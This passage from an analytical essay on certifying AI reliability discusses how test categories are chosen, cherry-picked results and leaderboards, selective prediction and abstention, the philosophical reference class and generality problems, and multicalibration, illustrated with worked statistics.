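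Narrowing the category also weakens the claim that a perfect record can support. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes software that turns plain descriptions into a formal language for engineering designs. In all 604 test cases, the final output conformed to the language's rules. The paper concludes, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is at least 99.51% for cases from the same mixture of four AI models. If each model handled a quarter of the cases, a claim about any one model would rest on 151 cases, and the lower bound would drop to 98.0%.

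If all four models received the same prompts, the 604 cases are not fully independent either. This problem is often worse in agent tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reviews AI developers' published safety results, including an OpenAI result that counts repeated runs on a single task, and warns against treating such runs as independent trials. In the insurer's case, 299 runs on one letter would show only how the system handles that letter.

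Results in one category may be some evidence about a similar one, but not every method uses that evidence. Rahrouh (2005), in *Bayesian Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration*, studied how many tests a system needs when it must handle several types of task, and assumed that the types were independent. On that assumption, a thousand successes with invoices are no evidence about how well the system handles complaints.

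### Categories chosen after the results

A supplier who cannot afford 299 cases per category might test 50 in each of the 40. Suppose the system is 90% reliable in all of them. Its chance of scoring at least 48 out of 50 in a given category is the sum of the chances of making no errors, one error and two errors:

0.9⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹ + 1,225 × 0.1² × 0.9⁴⁸ ≈ 0.005 + 0.029 + 0.078 ≈ 0.112

Suppose a system is 90% accurate in each of 40 categories of letters, and its supplier tests it on 50 letters from each. Luck alone would produce a score of 48 or higher in about 11% of the categories, or four or five of the 40. The supplier could certify the system for these and advertise a tested accuracy of at least 96% in each. Every count would be right, but accuracy on new letters would fall back to 90%. About five other categories would score 42 or lower, and a supplier who excluded them as known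 weaknesses would be excluding categories where the system is just as accurate as in the rest.

Even an honest, careful team does the same thing when it looks at its results and then writes down where the product works.

Reporting only the best of several scores tends to inflate the result, whether the choice is among task categories or among systems. A well-documented recent case in AI evaluation involves systems. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

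To see how much luck could contribute, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, which had its own models on the site. They could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so the experiment shows what a company can gain from this policy but not how much Meta gained.

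Researchers can also make a method look better by choosing which datasets to report. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 standard datasets. By choosing just four datasets to report, about as many as most studies use, a researcher could present any one of six methods (46%) as the best, and 77% of the methods as being in the top three. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) makes the same point with a deliberately pointless change to a standard method, which makes it ignore the first quarter of every data series. On 20 hand-picked datasets, the altered method beats the original.

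The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more categories to choose from. The chance that at least one of 40 categories passes by luck is at most the sum of the 40 separate chances, so the certifier can keep the total to 5% by allowing each category 5% ÷ 40, or 0.125%. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. If the supplier had named one category beforehand, 49 successes out of 50 would have been good evidence of reliability above 90%, because a system that is 90% reliable does that well only 3.4% of the time. With 40 categories to choose from, even 50 out of 50 is not enough, because a 90% reliable system has a 0.5% chance of a perfect score in any one category. The supplier would need 64 successes in a row to bring that chance below 0.125%.

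The correction is too strict when the results tend to rise and fall together, as they do if categories share cases. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that picking the best of 27 related model versions can require the same adjustment as picking the best of 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how similar the versions are. In their audit of another leaderboard, 391 of 394 claims that one model was better than the model ranked next to it lacked statistical support even before any correction for selection.

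Testing on new data is often a better remedy. The supplier can use the first 50 cases in each category to look for strong ones, then test the four or five it finds on 50 new cases each. If the system is really 90% reliable, each category has only an 11% chance of scoring at least 48 again, so more likely than not, none of them will.

A supplier can also fix the categories, the scoring rules and the number of attempts before anyone sees the results. In *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system for writing personalised content, the developers fixed the test data, scoring and stopping rules in advance, limited how often they could modify the system and kept a record of all failed attempts. After seeing results on the formal test data, they could no longer tune a later version on those data and present its score as independent confirmation.

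Outsiders need some record of such a plan because they rarely have a second measurement to compare. According to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), 98.2% of the nearly 50,000 model-benchmark pairs in its collection each had results from only one party.

Leaving out cases is not always a trick. When OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, it left out 23 whose solutions did not reliably pass on OpenAI's computers, and it listed all 23. If GPT-5 had failed every one of them, its score on the full set would have been about 71.5%, and if it had solved them all, about 76.1%. OpenAI's stated reason for the exclusions had to do with the test equipment and not with GPT-5's answers, and the list lets readers work out the possible effect. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes such exclusions as fairly common.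 Epoch leaves out 16 problems itself and calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points. (It now labels the whole benchmark "flawed".)

Readers have less information about a model when a whole benchmark is missing. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without scores on MMLU, an older general-knowledge test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers may drop a test because all the top models now do well on it, but also for strategic reasons or to save money.

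### How much of the work the claim covers

A narrow claim can be true, well tested and still of little use. Suppose a system that answers customers' requests is 99% reliable on the 40% of requests inside its stated category and 70% reliable on the rest. A firm that sends it everything gets

0.4 × 99% + 0.6 × 70% = 81.6%

Out of 1,000 requests, the system gets 184 wrong, and only four of those are inside the category. If the firm needs 90% of all its requests handled correctly, and the error rates inside and outside the category stay the same, the category has to cover about 69% of requests.

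The firm does better if the system declines the requests it is likely to get wrong and passes them to staff. Researchers call this selective prediction. One part of the system produces an answer, and another releases or withholds it, usually by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on weighing the harm of an error against the harm of declining.

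Two numbers describe how such a system performs: the share of cases it answers and the error rate among those answers. A stricter threshold lowers the share answered and, if the confidence score is any good, the error rate too. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives a curve. (The technical literature calls the share answered "coverage". It equals the share of use covered only if the test cases match real use.)

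*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind. A language model attempted each of 100 items four times, and a vote decided the answer. A simple statistical model then scored how trustworthy each answer was, using signs such as how closely the four attempts agreed.

| Share answered | Correct answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 of 50 | 6% |
| 75% | 53 of 75 | 29% |
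| 100% | 62 of 100 | 38% |

The system could answer only half of the items with few errors (three in 50, or 6%). It got six of the next 25 most confident items right and nine of the 25 least confident, so the confidence score did not help rank the lower half. The 6% is also uncertain, because with so few answers the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting error rates from fewer than 50 answers. A system that answers one case in 20 would need a test of 5,980 cases to collect the 299 answers that can show 99% reliability.

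The share of questions a system can answer within a given error limit also depends on how its confidence is measured. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the small open model Qwen-7B could answer only 0.9% of the questions in one science test within a 10% error limit when the confidence score was the average probability of the words in its answer. The share rose to 46.3% when the model checked its own answer instead. On a different test, about common misconceptions, self-checking did worse than another simple score.

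The curve can also differ between subgroups. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, in many languages. When interpreting commands to a voice assistant, with each language's threshold set to keep observed errors within 5%, the model answered 80% of the English cases, 14 points more than in the average language. The margin of error on that gap runs from 6 to 24 points, and there was no clear evidence that any particular language did worse than English. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence followed from another, the model answered half of the cases and was wrong on 8% of its answers in English and 29% in Urdu. No threshold brought the error on this task down to 5% in any language. These results are somewhat optimistic, because the thresholds were chosen on the same cases used to measure errors.

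Whether declining is worthwhile depends on what happens to the declined cases. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested 28 models on questions about current Australian clinical policy. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 20.4% of the questions and answered 24.8% wrongly, a lower rate of wrong answers than ten models with higher accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 70.1% correctly, compared with about 55% for Haiku, but it declined only 3.6% and answered 26.3% wrongly. A clinic that passes declined questions to a doctor might therefore accept Haiku, while one with no doctor available would do better with Sonnet. However, Haiku gave only about two fewer wrong answers than Sonnet. Claude Fable 5.1 did better than both, declining nothing and answering 16.1% wrongly.

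### Can users tell where the category ends?

A category's reliability figure gives no guidance if nobody can tell, at the time of use, whether a case belongs to the category. An AI-text detector may work better on reviews by one model than on reviews by another, but a website checking whether a machine wrote a review does not know which model might have written it. "Routine cases" has a similar problem if staff learn that a case was routine only after solving it. A letter's language, its length and whether it is handwritten are much better features for defining a category, because a clerk or a simple program can check them before the system is used.

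Even when the feature is visible, users may not think of it as a boundary. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples across 79 tasks of how people predicted where else a model would succeed after seeing it get something right or wrong. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. Those models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) still treats this mismatch as a problem, but relies on earlier research for the point.

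Showing the system's confidence may help. In an experiment on high-stakes decisions, *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that displayed confidence levels helped people follow correct advice and rely less on wrong advice, though they still tended to follow wrong advice. This works only if the confidence is informative. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six AI companies to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The models gave 80 or more to 72% of their wrong answers and below 50 to only 9%. No model declined a question, but the test gave no credit for declining.

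A model's internal state may indicate whether a problem is solvable more reliably than its output does. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models carried internal information about whether a problem was solvable, even when they answered an unsolvable one. A developer might be able to use this information to stop a model from answering such problems.

The evidence on users is indirect. It covers what people expect of AI and when they follow its advice, but a certifier would want to know whether a trained clerk or nurse who has been told a system's tested range notices when a case falls outside it. The participants are also often not the people who would use the product. Of 22 studies of reliance on AI that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Professionals may do better with cases they know well,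 or they may do worse if they are in more of a hurry.

### Are narrow claims the safest?

A supplier might reply that a narrow claim is safest, because the supplier promises little and the tests support all of it. This reply has some merit. Kaur argues that safety tests provide evidence about a definite set of claims, and that a laboratory can calculate in advance which claims a clean result would support.

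However, a narrower claim does not by itself prevent any failures. In the example of the customer requests, 184 out of 1,000 still go wrong if the firm sends everything to the system. The supplier's claim covers four of them, and the other 180 are now blamed on whoever used the product outside its category. To avoid those failures, the user has to recognise which work falls outside the category and have somewhere else to send it. A hospital department with one type of scanner and trained staff may well manage this, but the parents who bought the baby monitor cannot, because they have no way to keep the baby in view of the camera all night.

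Staff probably usually keep some, but not all, unsuitable requests away from the system. Suppose they keep three quarters of them away. Out of every 1,000 requests, the system then receives 550 and gets 49 wrong, so its reliability in use is about 91%. The supplier's claim of 99% remains true of the 400 requests inside the category.

The supplier can take back some of this risk by building the check into the product, much as an automated vehicle can monitor whether it is still within its operational design domain. A certifier can then test the check and the answers together on the full mix of requests. If the built-in check let through as many unsuitable requests as the staff did, the certifier would report 501 right answers, 49 wrong ones and 450 refusals per 1,000 requests. The buyer could see how many errors to expect and how many requests the staff would still have to handle.

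## Is there one correct category for a system?

A system's reliability differs between categories, and a buyer may want to know which category gives its true reliability. Philosophers have long looked for such a category, first to explain what the probability of a single event is and later to explain when a belief is justified, but they have not agreed on one. Their attempts are still useful to a certifier because each proposed rule fails in a specific way.

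### One photograph, three figures

A nurse standing by a window photographs a mole on a patient's arm with her phone. An AI system labels the mole harmless. Suppose the clinic requires 90% reliability and tests of the system gave these invented results.

| Category that includes this photograph | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Photographs of moles | 94% |
| Phone photographs of moles | 85% |
| Phone photographs of moles in daylight | 96% |

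The system passes in the broadest category, fails in the next and passes again in the narrowest of the three. It gets 74% of phone photographs in artificial light right, and these make up half of all the phone photographs. Dividing the photographs by the patient's age or the make of phone might change the result again. The narrowest possible category contains only this photograph. The system's success rate in that category is either 100% or 0%, and nobody knows which until a doctor examines the mole.

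John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. In his made-up example, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. Someone advising an Englishman with consumption has two good statistics that support opposite advice. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Hans Reichenbach advised, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available. For the nurse, that might be phone photographs in daylight. But testers may also have good statistics on phone photographs of patients over 70, and too few daylight photographs of those patients to combine the two classes. Neither class is narrower than the other, so the nurse is in the same position as Venn's adviser. The narrowest usable class can also change when someone collects more data,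 even if the system stays the same.

The problem is most obvious for people who define probability as frequency, but Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that versions of it also arise for the main rival definitions. He proposed treating conditional probability as basic. On this view, a label has a probability of being correct given that the photograph is of a certain kind, but it need not have an unconditional probability of being correct.

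### The same problem for beliefs

According to process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. The nurse's belief that the mole is harmless came from one series of events, which will never happen again. Only a type of process can have a success rate, and every series of events belongs to many types.

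*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) gives the example of Smith, who looks through a window of her house and sees a maple tree. The process behind her belief is a case of seeing, of judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window. The generality problem is that these types differ widely in reliability, so reliabilism has no implications for Smith's belief until someone says which type counts.

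Conee and Feldman want any solution to follow a general principle, fit plausible judgments about which beliefs are justified, and avoid bringing in another standard, such as whether the evidence was adequate. To explain why choosing case by case is not enough, they imagine someone who claims that the "suitable type" of horse wins races but identifies that type only by looking at the winners.

Feldman had earlier identified two mistakes in choosing a type, which closely match choosing a category that is too narrow or too broad. A type so narrow that it has only one instance is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. A type that is too broad groups together beliefs that plainly differ in how well justified they are. Conee and Feldman concluded that the prospects for a solution were "worse than bleak". Other philosophers were more hopeful, and their rules can be tested on the nurse's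 photograph.

### Rules that leave the category broad

Juan Comesaña (2006) proposed defining the type of process as forming a given belief on the basis of given evidence. The nurse's evidence is that the system labels the mole harmless. As Buijsman points out, users have the same evidence whatever the input was, so this type includes photographs in any light. If the screen also warned her about artificial light, her evidence would be different and the type could be narrower. Under this rule, a supplier can change the category by telling users more, without modifying the system.

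Jack Lyons (2019) proposed that two processes belong to the same type if they follow the same steps with the same parameter values. His parameters are factors that change how a person processes information, not the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The system runs the same program on every photograph and the nurse accepts whatever label appears, so the type is again all photographs of moles. Lighting affects how often the label is right, but it does not change the steps. An update to the system presumably would change them, so Lyons's rule at least separates the test results of different versions.

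*A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* (Olsson, 2016) relies on how people ordinarily describe things. Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that people tend to call an object a chair rather than a piece of furniture or a kitchen chair. Such middle-level categories are more informative than broad ones and take less mental effort than narrow ones. Olsson expects people to use a similar level when they describe how a belief was formed, saying "seeing" rather than "perceiving" or "seeing clearly". He reports experiments by Martin Jönsson in which people largely agreed on how to classify belief-forming processes, in some cases unanimously. People also tended to consider a belief justified when they considered the process that produced it reliable.

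Jönsson used everyday scenarios. Buijsman thinks people would very likely say the nurse believes the mole is harmless "because the AI says so", a description that again covers every photograph.

Goldman objected that a process can go from reliable to unreliable and back as the category narrows, which also happens in the mole example. Seeing someone is a reliable way to recognise them, seeing them partly hidden is not, and seeing them partly hidden but with a clear view of the face is reliable again. In reply, Olsson revised his rule to choose the broadest category with the same verdict on reliability as the narrowest category anyone has raised. For the photograph taken at the window, the narrowest category is phone photographs in daylight, where the system is reliable, so the rule selects "photographs of moles". For one taken under a lamp, it selects "phone photographs", where the system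 is unreliable.

Either way, the narrowest category determines the verdict, so the verdict depends on which categories someone has thought of. If nobody had mentioned lighting, the narrowest category for the window photograph would have been phone photographs, and the system would have failed. A certifier needs a method for finding the classification people ought to use. Olsson acknowledges that he has not given one and has only described how people classify processes.

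### A rule that never stops dividing

James Beebe (2004) came closest to what a careful tester does. He first limited the choice to types whose members solve the same problem, by the same procedure, with the same basic mental equipment. Within these limits, he divided the type by any factor that changes the probability of success, and stopped when no further division made a difference. A factor F is relevant to a type T if

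P(success | T and F) ≠ P(success | T)

For the moles, lighting would be a relevant factor, but the day of the week would not. The correct type is the broadest one that no relevant factor can divide.

Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, proved that this rule cannot work as it stands. Any type T with a success rate between 0 and 1 contains cases in which the process succeeded (T+) and cases in which it failed (T−). The success rate in T+ is 1, which differs from the rate in T, so being in T+ is a relevant factor and T has to be divided. The division can end only at types with a success rate of 1 or 0. For example, "photographs of moles" splits into those the system labels correctly and those it labels incorrectly, so every correct label, even a lucky guess, comes from a perfectly reliable process.

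Buijsman illustrates the collapse with an example from Lyons, in which someone tries to multiply two numbers by adding them. Among the positive whole numbers, this gives the right answer only for 2 × 2, because m × n = m + n is equivalent to (m − 1)(n − 1) = 1.

| Both numbers lie between | Multiplications that adding gets right |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 and 10 | 1% |
| 1 and 2 | 25% |
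| 2 and 2 | 100% |

Each narrower range has a higher success rate, so applying Beebe's rule narrows the range until it reaches 2 × 2, where the method counts as perfectly reliable.

Counting a factor only if it moves the success rate across the reliability threshold does not prevent the collapse. If T is below the threshold but includes some successes, T+ is above it, and if T is above the threshold but includes some failures, T− is below it. Ignoring small differences does not prevent the collapse either. If the success rate in T is r, then T+ differs from it by 1 − r and T− differs by r, so at least one differs by 50 percentage points or more. The rule would have to ignore differences of that size to prevent the collapse.

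Beebe adapted his rule from Wesley Salmon's 1971 solution to the reference class problem, but left out a restriction. Salmon allowed only divisions made without referring to the outcome. When drawing balls from an urn, one may single out every draw that follows a red ball, but not every draw of a red ball. Salmon's restriction rules out T+ and T−.

Dutant and Olsson object that the remaining factors can still make a bad method look good. In their example, Smith calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. She is right much more often in places where maples grow, and "near maple trees" does not obviously refer to the outcome. Similarly, an AI system that labels every mole harmless is 98% reliable in a clinic where 98% of moles are harmless, even though it misses every cancer. Anyone could have chosen this clinic as the category in advance.

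That 98% is a valid probability that a given label is correct, but it is poor evidence that the system can tell one mole from another. Dutant and Olsson argue that a theory of justification needs something more like that ability. Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert have since argued that statistical tools can do more about the reference class problem when someone has to make many predictions at once.

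A rule that did stop dividing categories could still leave two that fit the same case. Suppose another system is always right when the photograph comes from a clinic camera or was taken in daylight, and always wrong about phone photographs in artificial light. A clinic-camera photograph taken in daylight belongs to both "clinic-camera photographs" and "photographs in daylight". No factor divides either category further, and neither contains the other. Dutant and Olsson give an abstract example of this kind. The photograph example works only if "clinic camera or daylight" does not count as a category, because that category would contain both of the others.

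### Measuring over similar cases

Buijsman leaves the type broad but limits the range of cases used to measure its reliability. He assumes that people can sometimes be justified in believing an AI system's output. But almost every AI system is unreliable over all possible inputs. An image classifier accepts any grid of pixels, including pure static, and usually has no label for nonsense. It can also misclassify realistic photographs, such as those of objects in strange poses. One model labeled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana. If justification required reliability over all inputs, nobody could be justified in believing the output of any of these systems, so Buijsman concludes that reliability must be measured over a smaller range of inputs.

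Someone could object that the nurse is not justified until she knows more about the system. Buijsman also accepts that a narrower type would in theory serve the same purpose as a narrower range, but he argues that the existing rules either leave the type broad or collapse. The two approaches are much the same for a certifier, because both produce a success rate for a limited set of cases.

He requires that the range have some minimum size and that nobody choose it by looking at where the process succeeds. These conditions rule out "2 × 2" as a category for the person who multiplies by adding, and would also rule out a supplier's list of the categories in which its system happened to score well.

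One way to meet both conditions is to measure reliability in normal circumstances, as Peter Graham has proposed for beliefs in general. Buijsman doubts that this works for AI. If "normal" means similar to the training data, the people who collected the data may have left out ordinary cases, such as a stop sign with bits of tape on it. If it means what the designers intended, overambitious designers make the range too wide, and designers can also make it too narrow. GPT-3, an early large language model, turned out to be good at tasks its makers had not expected. The objection about designers' intentions matters less to a certifier, who can treat the stated intention as a promise, test it and refuse the certificate if the system falls short.

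Buijsman proposes measuring reliability over inputs similar to the actual input. One possible measure of similarity he cites takes the difference between two inputs on each feature, divides it by that feature's typical spread, and adds up the results. Suppose a bank uses AI to assess loan applications, and the typical spread is 10 years for age and €10,000 for income. Two applicants who differ by 5 years and €20,000 are then 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 apart. The bank would measure reliability over every plausible applicant within a set distance of the actual one. Under this approach, a face classifier in Gender Shades is reliable for a white man's photograph and unreliable for a Black woman's, because its reliability is measured over different faces in each case.

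He adds a restriction on content. If the system labels a mole suspicious, the range should include other moles that it labels suspicious and other moles that really are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 moles are cancerous, and the system finds 40 of these, misses 10 and wrongly flags 20 harmless moles. Its overall accuracy is 97%. For the label "suspicious", the range is the 60 moles it flagged and the 10 cancers it missed, and it was right about 40 of these 70, or 57%. For "harmless", the same calculation gives 97%.

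Finally, the system's success must not be an accident. Buijsman discusses the example of Fortuna, who has seen only one barn, a yellow one, and now thinks every yellow building is a barn. This happens to be true in her area, where many buildings of other colours are only barn fronts, so she is always right, but by luck. A mole classifier would also be right by luck if it had learned to recognise a particular clinic's camera and that clinic photographed only harmless moles.

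The proposal has several weaknesses, some of which Buijsman acknowledges. He says only that the range should be reasonably large but not too large. He leaves a full account of accidental success to later work. He also sets aside the questions of over what period to measure reliability and whether worse errors should count for more.

A more serious difficulty is that measuring similarity requires a list of features, and choosing the features brings back the original problem. A photograph of a mole may be closer, pixel by pixel, to one of a different mole in the same light than to one of the same mole under a lamp. Buijsman discusses young birds that recognise a parent by a red spot on its beak. He would vary the shape of the beak but not the colour of the spot, because the birds rely on the red, and he also considers a green spot implausible. But if the way a process works decides which changes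 count, he comes close to breaking his own condition that the range should not depend on success. A certifier would also have to publish a separate figure for each photograph if each had its own range of similar cases.

### Reliability for a user and a use

Other philosophers start from how people use the system and are less concerned with finding the correct category for an isolated output. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán defends computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, even if nobody can follow its inner workings. Evidence of reliability can come from technical tests, from good scientific practice in building and using the system, and from scrutiny by other experts.

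Durán applies this to a notorious system from 2016. Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals, and reported a score of 0.954, where random guessing would give 0.5. Durán replies that sorting the photographs correctly does not justify believing that someone is a criminal, because there is no scientific basis for inferring crime from facial features. In terms of task categories, the test supports at most a claim about sorting photographs like these, which is a different task from identifying criminals.

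But choosing the task does not determine the range of inputs. Durán borrows a definition of a reliable instrument as one that usually gives good results over "an appropriate range of cases", but this phrase does not specify which range is appropriate.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that computational reliabilism should assess the whole process by which a person forms a belief, including what the person does with the output. They describe a robot that helps police search places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. If its screen shows "door, 100%", a new user may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful.

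Suppose that 960 of 1,000 such labels are correct. A new user who believes them all is right 96% of the time. A trained user rejects 30 of the 40 wrong labels and 10 of the correct ones, so 950 of the 960 labels she accepts are correct, or about 99%. If the police require 98%, the robot is reliable only for the trained user. For this reason, Schmidt and Blatt want certifiers to assess users' training as well as the machine. For example, the robot's radiation map currently shows radiation only from solid objects, and an officer who did not know this might think a contaminated laboratory was safe.

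They also argue that the threshold rises with the moral stakes. They start from a much-debated example in which a driver remembers that her bank is open on Saturdays. Many people would say that she knows the bank will be open if missing the deadline would mean a small fine, but that she needs to check if missing it would be disastrous. Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes can affect what someone knows. A certifier does not have to settle this, because a reliability figure and a threshold are separate numbers. The new user's 96% stays the same whatever the robot is looking for, and the police can require a higher figure when it is looking for a bomb.

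In their August preprint *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) compare AI systems to drugs. A drug works only at certain doses and for certain patients, and trials produce information about these conditions as well as evidence that the drug works. Ratti and Zuchowski want developers to document an AI system's conditions in the same way, including who can use it, on what hardware and software, and with what kind of data. They distinguish a system's reliability in its original setting from its "use-reliability" in a new one. For example, a system that learned to recognise covid-19 by its early symptoms may become less accurate as the virus mutates.

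On this account, a hospital has reason to expect reliable results if its conditions fall within the documented boundaries. Like Buijsman's proposal, this account depends on similarity, but the comparison is between settings rather than single inputs, and the hospital has a list to check. Someone still has to judge whether the hospital is similar enough, just as a doctor has to judge whether a patient is similar enough to the people in a drug trial.

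In another preprint from August, *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) considers what belongs to the system and argues that the ability to get things right belongs to a language model together with the tools, records and reviewers available for a particular task. A model has a way to catch new mistakes if it can run its code, read the error message and try again, but not if it has to answer in one go. Reynolds calls a description of these sources of information and correction a truth-tracking profile.

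The profile gives testers a reason to expect similar results on some untested tasks. Reynolds predicts that access to documents will help most with tasks that depend on records, and that checking an answer for consistency will help most where the model tends to contradict itself. If these predictions are right, a tester could group tasks by the kind of checking they need, even if their subjects have little in common. The predictions are not yet confirmed, and Reynolds sets out what would count against them.

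### Is the choice arbitrary?

Even if no category is uniquely correct, a supplier may not be free to choose whichever one it likes. Some philosophers deny that there is a single correct category without concluding that any choice is acceptable. According to Dutant and Olsson's survey, Mark Heller holds that the right type varies with context, while Klemens Kappel holds that no facts determine the right type and that this is not a serious objection to reliabilism.

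Conee and Feldman reply to Heller that context usually fails to single out a type of process, but they allow for exceptions. In a passage that Olsson quotes, the owner of an old car lists three ways to start it, says which ones usually work and then uses one. Because he has named the alternatives, it is clear what he means when he calls the process reliable. A certificate can be just as clear if it states its category. Its reliability figure is then true or false of that category, regardless of who chose the category or why.

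The category a certificate should state depends on the decision people will base on it. Suppose the system in the mole example labels 96% of clinic-camera photographs correctly.

| Decision | Figures that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Should the health authority buy the system for all its clinics? | All photographs, in the authority's own mix: 94% |
| Should a clinic let its staff use phones? | Phone 85%, clinic camera 96% |
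| Should the nurse move to the window and take another photograph? | Phone in daylight 96%, phone in artificial light 74% |

All these figures can be true at once, and nobody has to decide which one is the system's real reliability. But each decision rules out many categories. The nurse cannot use a category based on whether the mole is cancerous, because she does not know this yet. She cannot use the 94% either, because it averages over lighting conditions that she could change. Categories can be divided further only while each one still has enough test cases. Buijsman's condition that nobody should choose a category for its good results applies to every decision.

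Two categories may still suit the same decision equally well, such as "clinic-camera photographs" and "photographs in daylight". Mark Wunderlich has proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on a list of reliabilities, one for each type that the process belongs to. A certifier can similarly publish a table of the system's reliability in each category. But the certifier still has to grant or refuse a certificate, and a cautious one could require the system to meet the threshold in every category on which users might act.

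A patient may also need a different figure than the health authority does, because the system has a 26% chance of mislabeling a phone photograph taken under a lamp. The authority's category is no more correct than the patient's. To choose between them, the certifier has to decide whom the certificate is for, which a theory of reference classes cannot determine.

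## Can statistical methods protect many categories at once?

A certifier who cannot decide between the health authority's category and the patient's could ask for figures that are accurate for both. Computer scientists and statisticians have developed methods that give guarantees for many categories at once, even if the categories overlap. Some correct the probabilities that accompany a system's answers, while others let the system give several possible answers when the right one is uncertain.

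### Calibration, group by group

Suppose a program gives each mole label a probability that the label is right. These probabilities are calibrated if 90% of the labels given a probability of 90% are right, and the same holds for every other value. This is a weak requirement. The system in the mole example was right on 94% of all photographs, so a program that gave every label a probability of 94% would be calibrated, even though the system was right on only 74% of phone photographs taken in artificial light.

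Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration. Someone first lists a family of groups. The predictions are multicalibrated if they are calibrated within every group on the list, so that at each predicted value the average prediction for the group's members matches the actual rate to within a tolerance α. (The definition ignores a small fraction of each group, because some predicted values occur too rarely to check.)

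Hébert-Johnson and colleagues studied predictions about people. For example, a bank's program might give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, including those who would repay. The same mathematics applies to predicting whether an AI system's label is right.

Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any predictions.
2. For each group and each predicted value, compare the average prediction with the observed rate.
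3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift the predictions for those cases by the difference.
4. Repeat until no group needs a correction.

Suppose the clinic has 1,100 test photographs, 900 from clinic cameras and 200 from phones. Of these, 100 of the phone photographs and 400 of the clinic-camera photographs were taken in artificial light, which makes no difference to the clinic cameras. The list has three groups: all photographs, phone photographs, and photographs in artificial light. The program starts by predicting 94% for every photograph.

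| Correction | Clinic camera | Phone, daylight | Phone, artificial light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Phone photographs marked 94% | 94% | 85% | 85% |
| Artificial-light photographs marked 85% | 94% | 85% | 74% |
| Phone photographs marked 85% | 94% | 96% | 74% |
| All photographs marked 94% | 96% | 96% | 74% |

Nobody listed "phone photographs in artificial light" as a group, but the second correction found them because, by then, they were the only photographs in artificial light marked 85%. This is why the definition requires checking each predicted value separately. A program that only had to match each group's overall average could have stopped at about 83% for these photographs. But multicalibration is not guaranteed to find every unlisted group, and with other numbers it could have missed this one.

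If the clinic requires 90% reliability, it can now use the system's labels for 1,000 of the 1,100 photographs and have a doctor examine the moles in the other 100.

### Why the corrections stop

When groups overlap, correcting one can spoil another. The first correction in the table moved the daylight phone photographs from 94% to 85%, although their true rate was 96%. However, every correction reduces the total error. If a correction applies to a share b of all cases and shifts their predictions by d, the average squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities falls by b × d². The first correction removed

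200/1,100 × 0.09² ≈ 0.0015

of an initial 0.0040. Since this distance can never drop below zero, the corrections cannot go round in circles. If each one applies to at least 1% of cases and fixes an error of at least five percentage points, it removes at least 0.000025, so there can be at most 160 of them from this start. (The full proof also allows for errors in measuring the rates.)

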